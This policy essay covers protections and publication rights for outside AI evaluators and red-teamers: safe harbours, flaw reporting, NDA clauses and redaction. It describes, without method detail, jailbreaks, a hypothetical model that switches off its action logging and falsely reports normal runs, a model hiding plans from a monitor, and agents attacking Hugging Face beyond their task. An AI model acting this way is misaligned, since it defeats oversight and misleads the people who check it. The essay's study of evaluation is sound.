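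*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford policy brief (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), summarises the same team's review of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. For one leading model from each, the team checked how researchers could get access, whether the company paid for reports of flaws and what research it promised not to punish. They also checked whether the company explained account suspensions and let users appeal them.

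None of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. Klyman and colleagues called their policies and practices "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Only some ran access programmes for researchers. These companies generally chose the participants themselves, which invites favouritism, and rejected applicants often heard nothing. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and the team found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

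The review is good evidence of what companies had published by early 2024, but weaker evidence of how often they punish researchers, because that part relies on informal discussions among the reviewers and their colleagues. The reviewers note that this sample leaves out anyone too worried to do the research. It also leaves out companies' own records, which might show many researchers working undisturbed. In the reviewers' experience, enforcement at OpenAI was often lax.

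### A promise not to punish

Longpre and colleagues proposed protecting researchers with two safe harbours, which are promises not to act against people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue the researcher, treats the research as authorised access, and waives the parts of its terms of service that would forbid it. In return, the researcher reports flaws promptly, avoids other people's data, and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company cannot be the sole judge of whether the researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgement for themselves at the time, which made their existing promises to security researchers much less reassuring.

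The technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. The company would either let a trusted body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. It would also reinstate anyone suspended for good-faith work.

Criminals could claim to be researchers. This is not much of a problem for the legal promise, because a court can afterwards examine what someone did, and a person who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt someone would lose the protection. A company's promise also does not affect criminal law. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company that sees an account asking hundreds of questions about pathogens has to decide straight away whether to block it, and a mistake could do great harm. Approval in advance therefore seems better than appeals for the most dangerous subjects, even though it excludes people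 without connections to a university.

Some companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model research, and by July 2024 it promised protection for "model issues research" that followed its policy. Anthropic started its jailbreak bounty after the paper appeared. Cohere allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks on its models but made no explicit legal promise. In February 2025 Klyman and colleagues still counted all three companies as partial exceptions, because it was unclear which activities the companies protected.

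### One report for several developers

A safe harbour protects the person who reports a flaw, but the report may still reach only one of the companies that need it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, called for better ways for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. FLARE-AI turns that work into an online form.

The form accepts any kind of flaw, including those that have not yet harmed anyone. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't take the report. Otherwise it requires only six answers, though someone willing to give more detail can answer up to 30 questions. The reporter can download the report or have the system send it to the developers,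 security agencies and public databases she chooses.

The design responds to complaints from both sides. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations and found that reporters wanted a short form, while the companies receiving reports wanted details. For example, a developer trying to reproduce a fault in Claude needs to know the version, the mode and whether the reporter used the website or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, which matters to those who fear losing their accounts.

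*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement in which a coordination centre forwards reports by subject. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop FLARE-AI, as did public databases and security coordinators. By June 2026, several of these organisations had committed to connecting to it. That is a useful start, but a company that agrees to receive reports has not agreed to repair anything by a deadline or to let the reporter publish. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to measure whether the form increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs.

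Sending a report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally. Reporters can send the report only to the companies whose models have the flaw, which is sensible until those companies have had time to respond.

### The same failure found by three people

In a hypothetical case, a developer uses the same safeguard for a public chatbot and its unreleased successor. On 1 March, three people independently discover a way of wording questions that gets past the safeguard and gets the model to give dangerous biological information. One is taking part in a bounty with terms like Anthropic's. Another is a red teamer testing the successor under an NDA like the one OpenAI used for its red teaming network. The third is an academic with an ordinary account. All three tell the developer that day, and it repairs the safeguard on 1 April. The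 wording also works on a rival company's chatbot.

The bounty participant may receive up to $35,000. She can announce at any time that she takes part in the programme, but she can never publish the wording without the developer's consent. She probably can't write that the safeguard failed either, because the terms also cover any other information related to the programme. She also can't warn the rival, because that would be disclosure outside the programme.

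The red teamer is in much the same position. His project may stay confidential indefinitely, and the developer decides whether to describe the failure in the system card when it releases the successor. If it does, readers will learn of the failure in the developer's words, perhaps months after he reported it. They may never learn of it if the developer shelves the successor.

The academic has no duty of confidentiality, so she could publish everything on 1 March, but that would be irresponsible while the wording still works. Following the custom in software security, she could say immediately that the safeguard fails on a class of biology questions, and wait to publish the wording until the developer has repaired the safeguard, or until 30 May, when 90 days have passed. She can warn the rival on the first day too, and should then also wait for its repair, until the same deadline at the latest.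 She should never publish the dangerous answers, because they would still be dangerous after a repair.

However, she may have broken the terms of service by running the test. Without a safe harbour, the developer could close her account on 2 March, leaving her unable to check whether the repair works.

The developer therefore gives the person it knows least about the most freedom to speak. This is partly deliberate, since the other two agreed to stay silent in exchange for money or early access. But rivals' customers and the general public made no such agreement, and they bear some of the harm when a failure stays secret.

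### Copycats and unreported flaws

Developers worry that people will copy a published jailbreak, or use it to work out a new one even after the original has been blocked. Only the second worry is a good reason to keep a resolved jailbreak secret. It has some merit if the developer has blocked only one wording, but none if the developer has rebuilt the safeguard and the old method no longer gives an attacker any useful clue.

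Bounties also can't keep a jailbreak secret if other people find it. In May 2025 Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media and other public forums, which suggests that jailbreaks weren't circulating only among its own participants. The participants' terms make no exception for jailbreaks that are already public, even though keeping quiet about them protects nobody.

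Researchers reply that flaws last longer when people are afraid to report them. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who shared sensitive findings only with close colleagues, delayed publication or chose harmless subjects to avoid trouble. Criminals don't have these worries, so honest researchers may be avoiding the very flaws that attract criminals. The FLARE-AI survey reports that many researchers did not know about the reporting channels OpenAI and Anthropic already had, and that such confusion contributes to people posting jailbreaks on social media.

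This reply supports easy private reporting more than it supports publishing working jailbreaks. Private bounties partly meet the need for such reporting, because they give people a safe channel and a reason to use it. They help less when a developer is slow to repair a flaw, because participants who are barred from publishing can't press the company with a deadline. A bounty could fix this and keep most of its secrecy by letting participants announce at once that a safeguard failed. They could then publish the method after a repair or after 90 days, unless the developer explains in writing why that method is still dangerous.

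## What testers sign, and the commercial reasons for it

People who enter a private bounty can read its secrecy rules before they apply. Organisations that evaluate a model before its release also sign confidentiality agreements, but outsiders rarely see them. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with these evaluators. Under these terms, an evaluator generally needs OpenAI's written consent to publish what it learned from a model the public doesn't have. OpenAI requires this largely for commercial reasons, because evaluators can learn things that its competitors would like to know.

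### The published clauses

OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative, so a particular contract may differ. In two of the excerpts, the evaluator is called the "Supplier", and these two seem to belong together.

One clause requires confidentiality. It covers any information about OpenAI that the evaluator obtains through the work, from finances and customers to programming techniques and research. It also covers the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's work product, which presumably includes its scores and report. The evaluator must keep all this strictly confidential and use it only for its work for OpenAI.

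Much of this is normal. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out that technology companies typically bar the firms they work with from passing on such information. Companies also usually expect a paid consultant's advice to stay private. But this clause keeps outside evaluators' findings confidential, and the public relies on those findings as a second opinion on a developer's claims.

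If an evaluator may not describe its agreement, its readers also can't tell whether OpenAI had to approve what they are reading. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing the excerpts, and has since gone further with at least one evaluator. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, which Apollo Research published in November 2026, describes an agreement that lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

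The confidentiality clause has three exceptions: information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, information the evaluator can show it already had, and information it rightfully gets from someone else who is free to share it. For example, an evaluator that brings its own test questions can keep using them.

The other "Supplier" excerpt deals with publication. It lets the evaluator use its work for research, teaching and academic papers on three conditions:

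- The use is not commercial.
- It discloses nothing confidential, unless OpenAI has given written permission in advance.
- OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing before anyone else sees it.

All three conditions apply together, so the evaluator needs approval even for a paper that contains no secrets. The ban on commercial use makes little difference to a university, but it could matter to a security company that publishes its research partly to attract customers.

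The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and does not limit the grounds for refusal. Evaluators would be better protected if the clause limited the review to the two purposes OpenAI gives for it, confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the post that accompanies the excerpts, OpenAI listed reports on GPT-5 by METR and the security company Irregular, and on an earlier model, o1, by Apollo, all published after such a review. These reports show that OpenAI approves serious work, but not how often it refuses or what evaluators leave out because they expect a refusal.

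The publication clause also makes any "Non-Public Model" confidential, along with its outputs and whatever the evaluator creates or discovers by using it. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. The definition includes individual versions and snapshots. If an evaluator tests a snapshot in June and OpenAI trains the model further before releasing it in August, the June snapshot is still non-public. Read literally, the clause keeps the June results confidential even though a model with the same name is on sale.

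The remaining excerpt uses the terms "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", so it probably comes from another kind of agreement. It is more generous to researchers, who may publish non-commercial results from the publicly available version without asking OpenAI. Confidentiality also ends two years after the information is disclosed, except that trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they qualify as trade secrets. In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

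| What the evaluator wants to publish | "Supplier" terms | "Researcher" terms |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial results from a released version | OpenAI must approve | No approval needed |
| Results from an unreleased snapshot | OpenAI must consent, with no end date | OpenAI must consent for two years, or longer for trade secrets |
| The same result, reached independently by colleagues who had no access to OpenAI's secrets | No exception listed | Allowed |

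The "Researcher" terms also allow disclosure when a court or a law requires it, but the researcher must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts allows an evaluator to warn the public or the authorities about a serious danger on its own initiative, although other parts of the agreements, or the law, may allow it.

Such terms were still in use almost a year later. In October 2026 Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent.

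### A serious fault in a model that nobody releases

These clauses matter most when a developer tests a model and then decides not to release it, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

A hypothetical evaluator, Dana, signs the "Supplier" terms and gets a snapshot of an unreleased model on 1 June 2026. She gives it 200 long tasks on a computer. In 8 of them (4%), the model switches off the program that records its actions and then reports that everything went normally. Dana tells the developer, which shelves the model in September. In January 2027 she asks to publish her findings.

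The developer has not released the snapshot, so it is still a non-public model. Dana found the 4% figure by using it, so the figure, the transcripts and her conclusion are all confidential. She can publish them only if the developer agrees in writing. If it refuses, she can ask again in 2030, but the terms of the clause will be the same.

If the developer had released the faulty snapshot, Dana would still have needed approval for her text, but she would have been in a better position because the model would have been public. The developer's right to withhold a finding therefore lasts longest when the model is too bad to release.

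The developer could reply that it did the right thing, and that there is nobody to warn because the public can't use the model. If developers expect bad publicity every time they shelve a model, they may also become less willing to let outsiders test the next one.

That reply has some merit, but a model can do harm without a public release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A break-in like that can harm a company whether or not it is a customer of the developer. A fault may also come from a training method that the developer will use again, or that a competitor is about to try.

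The "Researcher" terms would eventually let Dana publish. If the two years run from the day she received the snapshot, she could do so on 1 June 2028. They might instead run from the day she found the fault, because the developer disclosed the model to her but not the fault.

The developer could still claim that the fault is a trade secret, since knowing about a failed experiment can save a competitor from repeating it. The claim would be fairly strong for the training method behind the fault, but weak for the fact that the model disabled its monitoring in 4% of tasks, which would barely help a competitor build a better model. But Dana might not be able to afford a lawsuit to settle the point.

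Two years is also a long wait in this industry. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in about 13 months, so Dana's warning might come after two more generations of models. A late warning would still be much better than none, because it would help researchers understand how such faults arise.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, the research non-profit Transluce says its staff will work inside OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They will use a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside the company. Transluce has editorial control over its report but may not publish results about internal-only models.

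OpenAI has partly made up for this. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take concerns to it directly. If Transluce finds a fault like Dana's, people with some authority over OpenAI's managers will hear about it. This is better than telling only the managers, but the public still depends on the committee to act.

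### The early testers of GPT-4

Evaluators had even fewer rights when they first tested GPT-4. METR has cautioned against treating its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as an audit. It did all of that work under NDAs and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the results would influence release decisions.

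The lack of a duty to report matters as much as the lack of a right to publish. An evaluator with a right to publish may still choose to say nothing, for instance to stay on good terms with the developer. A duty to report would remove that choice, and the evaluator could cite it when the developer complains.

METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, also had limited access. The centre received several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them, meaning train them further for particular tasks. It never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the centre would need to run more experiments, using the final model and its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge the risks reliably. Readers of the card learned of these limits only because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

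In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, the red teamer Nathan Labenz describes how he lost his access. He writes that he got GPT-4 in August 2022 as a business customer, was astonished by it, and asked to join the safety review. He says he then tested it 80 hours a week for two months without pay. The early version tried to satisfy any request. When he played an extremist who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. A later version, which OpenAI said should refuse such requests, still answered when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

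Labenz told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4, but that the company did not have the model under control and the next generation might be too dangerous to release. He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for release, and OpenAI would not tell him. He then consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to approach OpenAI's board. The board member he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it.

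By Labenz's account, another red teamer told OpenAI about their conversation. OpenAI called him to a video meeting and removed him from the programme for talking to people outside the company. The board member then wrote to him that she had heard he was guilty of indiscretions and that she would pursue the matter internally. Labenz considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress but decided against it. He told the story publicly only in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Labenz says he had kept quiet partly to avoid giving criminals ideas and partly because he feared damaging his relationship with OpenAI.

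Only Labenz has given an account of the removal, and he has an interest in presenting himself well, but other evidence supports the background to his story. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) described about 50 academics and experts who tested GPT-4 over six months. Labenz put the number at about 30, perhaps because he was there for only part of that time. One member, the chemical engineer Andrew White, told the newspaper that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. His interview appeared a month after GPT-4's release, so at least some testers could speak about alarming results once the model was public.

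If Labenz's account is accurate, OpenAI had a defensible reason to remove him. He had discussed an unreleased model's capabilities and safety with friends outside the company, which would clearly breach confidentiality under the wording OpenAI published in 2025. Talking to the board member is different, because a company's board is part of the company. A tester who believes that managers are ignoring a danger needs someone above them to tell, and Labenz had to find that person through friends. A right to approach a board committee, like the one Transluce has, would have spared him much of this trouble.

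Developers also enforce secrecy against their own staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi discusses three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but worries that they will discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. That is plausible even if OpenAI was right, because employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably say less than they could.

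### The commercial argument

Developers have a commercial argument for these agreements as well as the safety reasons. Testers learn things that rivals would pay for. If developers couldn't keep those things secret, they would give testers less access, and the tests would be worse. On this argument, the public should accept some secrecy because it makes good tests possible.

How much a rival would pay for a tester's information depends on what the tester has seen. An artist who uses a video model through a website learns roughly what it can do and perhaps when it will come out. Some evaluators now see far more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them source code, training data, technical documentation and conversations with its engineers. Some of that could save a competitor months of work.

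METR and Apollo have worked with OpenAI, and METR also works with Anthropic, so one small organisation may hold secrets from two direct competitors. According to Reuters, the companies worry that evaluators' staff will carry proprietary information to rivals. They have discussed having their own employees watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which presumably make evaluators wait before taking such work elsewhere. These measures address the risk of leaks without giving the developer any say over an evaluator's conclusions.

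The claim that developers would give less access without secrecy is harder to establish. Access is mostly voluntary, so a developer can usually refuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) advises that assessors should show they can handle sensitive material before they receive it, and lists confidentiality agreements among the safeguards. But the Forum is an industry body, so it has reason to exaggerate how much secrecy its members need.

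Evaluators seem to share the concern, which is better evidence. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI. They said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

But one recent agreement combines unusually deep access with freedom to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic protects some of its most valuable information, including the architecture of its models, by not showing it to them.

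OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 gave evaluators less access and, in some respects, less freedom to publish. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such work yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

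This comparison suggests that a developer can give up control over findings without cutting off access. It doesn't refute the commercial argument, because both companies were under public pressure after the summer's incidents and Anthropic still insists on confidentiality for some information. The argument's premise is strong if the alternative is no confidentiality at all, but much weaker if developers keep confidentiality and give up only their veto over findings.

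There is good evidence that less access makes tests worse. Examples include the Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4 and Apollo's later test of GPT-5.5, in which only the reasoning traces showed that the model suspected it was being tested. During the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

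However, a better test doesn't necessarily leave the public better informed. Suppose a model has ten serious faults. An evaluator with deep access finds nine, but the developer allows it to publish only three. Another evaluator, using only the finished product, finds four and publishes them all. The public learns more from the second test, but users may still be better off with the first if the developer repairs all nine faults. The commercial argument therefore depends on whether developers repair unpublished faults, which secrecy makes difficult to check.

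### When a risk is also a trade secret

The commercial argument depends on a developer being able to keep its trade secrets private while the evaluator publishes the risks, but the secrets and the risks often overlap. A person with knowledge of past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

A hypothetical report has three findings. The first is that the model hid its plans from a monitoring system in 3% of long tasks. The second is that it learned to do this after the developer began to penalise suspicious reasoning during training. The third is how strong the penalty was, what data it was used on, and at what stage.

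The 3% figure describes a risk and is of little use to a rival. The exact settings are close to a recipe, and the public doesn't need them. The disagreement is over whether to publish the cause. Researchers need it to judge whether the next model will have the same fault, and other developers need it to avoid making the same mistake, but it also reveals something about how the company trains its models. Withholding it for commercial reasons would be worse for safety, because a rival that learned from the mistake might build a safer model.

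Apollo's work at OpenAI may run into this problem. Part of its task is to find out whether training gives models an incentive to undermine the controls on them, and it can hardly support an answer without describing the training. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons including "IP protection" (intellectual property). Under terms that Zvi quotes, OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

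Readers may therefore have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly if its techniques rely on a company's intellectual property.

This overlap is a serious problem for the "Supplier" terms, which make all findings from an unreleased model confidential whether or not they would help a competitor. It is less serious if an agreement lets the developer redact specific technical details but requires it to explain how each one would help a competitor. In the example, the developer could remove the settings and perhaps describe the cause in general terms, but it would have no commercial reason to hide the 3% figure.

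### How METR keeps secrets

An evaluator can ease a developer's worries about leaks by protecting information well. METR published an outline of how it does this in February 2026. Its confidentiality policy has six levels, from public to information that only a small group inside METR may know. The strictest rules cover information about unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR will test them and which developer made them. METR shares its own test methods much more widely and eventually publishes much of that work.

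METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone present knows which model it is, and call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers testing a model can give it prompts or read its answers. METR also makes a separate secret copy of its software for each evaluation. These measures limit what a thief who got into one project, or a careless colleague on another, could learn.

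New employees practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one training. They also learn to avoid slips that are easy to overlook. For example, a meeting title shown on a screen outside the room or a bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge.

Testers can reveal which unreleased model they have by truthfully denying that they have others. Suppose METR's staff said "we don't have that model" whenever this was true and otherwise refused to comment. A journalist could ask about five unreleased models, receive four denials and one refusal, and work out which model METR was testing. Staff therefore shouldn't confirm or deny that they have access to a model.

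METR backs up these habits with technical controls. It requires approved devices for most services, restricts which programs can run on its computers, and commissions security tests and audits at least once a year. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time. This is some independent evidence that the controls are well designed, but it doesn't show how well they work over time.

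METR asks its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Outside official statements, they should avoid saying, for example, that no company has a model close to doing a certain task. This is sensible, because such a remark would draw on everything METR had seen in confidence. But it means METR's researchers may have to stay silent in a public debate when they know one side is wrong.

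## Who decides what an evaluator's report says

Developers usually read a draft of an evaluator's report before publication, and what they may do with that draft has changed quickly. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings, though it could still remove confidential details. Three weeks later METR published a major assessment of Anthropic from which the company had removed most of the best evidence.

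### Comment, fact-check, redaction and approval

A developer with a right to comment can tell the evaluator what it thinks of a draft, for instance that the summary is too gloomy, and the evaluator may ignore the comment. In a fact-check, the developer points out mistakes, such as a wrong date or the wrong version of a model. A careful evaluator corrects real mistakes but decides for itself which objections are right.

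If the developer must approve a report, it has the final say over everything in it, even when the report contains no secrets, whereas a right to redact covers only specified confidential details.

In practice, the rights to comment, redact and approve can overlap. An evaluator takes a comment more seriously when it comes from a company that can block the report or refuse to supply the next model. A redaction right can also be so broad that it works like approval. If the developer may remove anything that isn't already public, it can remove almost every finding about an unreleased model. The effect of a redaction right therefore depends largely on how narrowly the agreement defines confidential information.

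If the evaluator may not mention a redaction, readers get a report that looks complete. Better terms let the evaluator say that something is missing and whether its conclusions depend on the missing part. The most generous terms let it describe the removed material in general language and publicly object to its removal.

### METR's reports on GPT-5 and on four companies

METR published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it. Someone who reads only the approved version can't tell whether OpenAI corrected a number, softened a sentence or requested no changes.

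METR got better terms for a larger project the next year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. In a thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that the companies "had no editorial control". METR sent them a draft a week before publication. It had told them that it was not asking for permission, but it made small corrections and additions in response.

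A company could also leave the project without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its non-public information. This meant it could withdraw after reading its private report and disliking it. The four companies named in the report stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. Even if no company withdrew, METR had to negotiate redactions with companies that could leave.

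METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. The companies also removed several interesting details, and the text doesn't mark where. Those details supported METR's main claims, so removing them probably made the report less vivid without misleading anyone. Unmarked redactions would be more serious if the missing details counted against those claims, and readers have to trust METR that none did.

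METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its work. This was one reason it offered them the silent exit. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the main question. METR still stands by its conclusions.

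Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary good editing. The missing comparisons are a bigger loss, because a regulator or a large customer would want to know which company controls its models worst. One reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation", and I think that is mostly right as long as access is voluntary. METR probably needs the companies for access rather than money. It is funded by donations, takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, and had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

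### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's next big report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was about a single company and an embarrassing event, the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for six days. They had planned one two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August to answer questions about how it had assembled the data, and on 15 August to give them a fuller set of transcripts, because they had pointed out in their second report that the earlier set was incomplete.

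This is a good reason to show a developer a draft. OpenAI learned what the investigators were missing and supplied it, so the published report rests on better evidence than the first draft did.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, which it had agreed at the outset to let the investigators describe. When it removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers about the gap. The first page includes a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

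The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty such quotations, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other passages and put the paraphrases in curly brackets to distinguish them from the agents' own words. OpenAI also removed some numbers and part of the name that one agent had given itself, which appears as "PHASEONE[big]".

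Readers can understand what the agent did without the full name. They lose more from the paraphrases, because the investigation was partly meant to find out why agents joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task, and the agents' exact words are evidence about that. Still, thirty original passages give a fair idea of the rest, and the brackets are an honest way to distinguish the paraphrases from the original text.

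OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrets, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They don't list these changes, which are harder to judge than a redaction because they leave no visible gap in the text. A report that opens with 700 agents attacking another company leaves a different impression from one that opens with OpenAI's willingness to let outsiders investigate, even if both contain the same facts.

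The investigators wanted to keep a good working relationship with OpenAI and feared deterring developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that both concerns had affected their judgement, but stood by their substantive claims. METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments.

OpenAI influenced the report most simply by setting its scope. It chose the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation did not cover how OpenAI had handled the incident or what it planned to change. Limiting the scope can keep findings out of a report without any redaction. The investigators explain these limits clearly, so readers at least know what the report leaves out.

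### Embedded evaluators and the promises of September

The Hugging Face investigators worked much like embedded evaluators, who are independent evaluators with staff inside the developer and access to its internal systems. An outside tester learns how a model behaves, but an embedded evaluator may also read code and documents, question employees, and find out how the company uses and monitors its models. Nearly everything an evaluator learns this way is non-public, so a right to redact "any non-public information" could cover almost the whole report.

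In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

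The short summary is defensible because a full account of how to evade the monitoring could help someone do it. Forbidding the evaluators to say whether OpenAI had removed anything is much harder to defend, since knowing that would not help anyone evade the monitoring. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let external evaluators publish their findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Constantin, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators desks, badges and laptops on 12 September, as well as the right to publish what they found. OpenAI then said that assessors should have "editorial independence". It wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before the work begins,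 and assessors to control their findings while developers protect sensitive information.

Neither phrase rules out redaction. A developer could honestly give up control over an evaluator's conclusions and still insist on removing the evidence for them. But the promises are much harder to reconcile with a right of approval, which is close to what the companies were reportedly still asking for in October.

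Two anonymous people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. The contract that Reuters saw is ambiguous. Its restriction on publishing confidential information could be an ordinary redaction right, but it would give the company approval over what evaluators publish if the contract treated every finding as confidential, as OpenAI's published "Supplier" terms do for unreleased models.

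Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that in its current talks, it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work and the two sides got to know each other.

OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

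Neither reply directly contradicts Reuters' sources. Anthropic described its talks as they stood when it replied, after they had reportedly changed, and confirmed that it wanted approval in some cases. OpenAI denied wanting approval of the *full* text, which doesn't rule out control over parts of it. The standard practice OpenAI described also doesn't match the clauses it published in 2025, which require written approval, or the monitoring project of summer 2026, in which evaluators could not disclose redactions. OpenAI may have changed its practice since then, or its standard may have exceptions.

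### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic set out its new terms on 15 October. Reuters described three tiers that the company was developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public. Evaluators in the third tier have access similar to an employee's and publication rights similar to the second tier's.

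METR is in the third tier, so Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. The models' architecture, customer data and legally privileged material remain off limits to METR.

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the first tier. It was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Reuters doesn't place Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, in a tier. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September. In October, Anthropic said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, which presumably applied to Faculty too.

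Faculty also has closer commercial ties to Anthropic. Constantin reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A right to publish is worth less to a firm that has so much to lose by using it. Anthropic itself wrote that a shared fund or a government should pay for evaluations, but that neither source of money exists yet.

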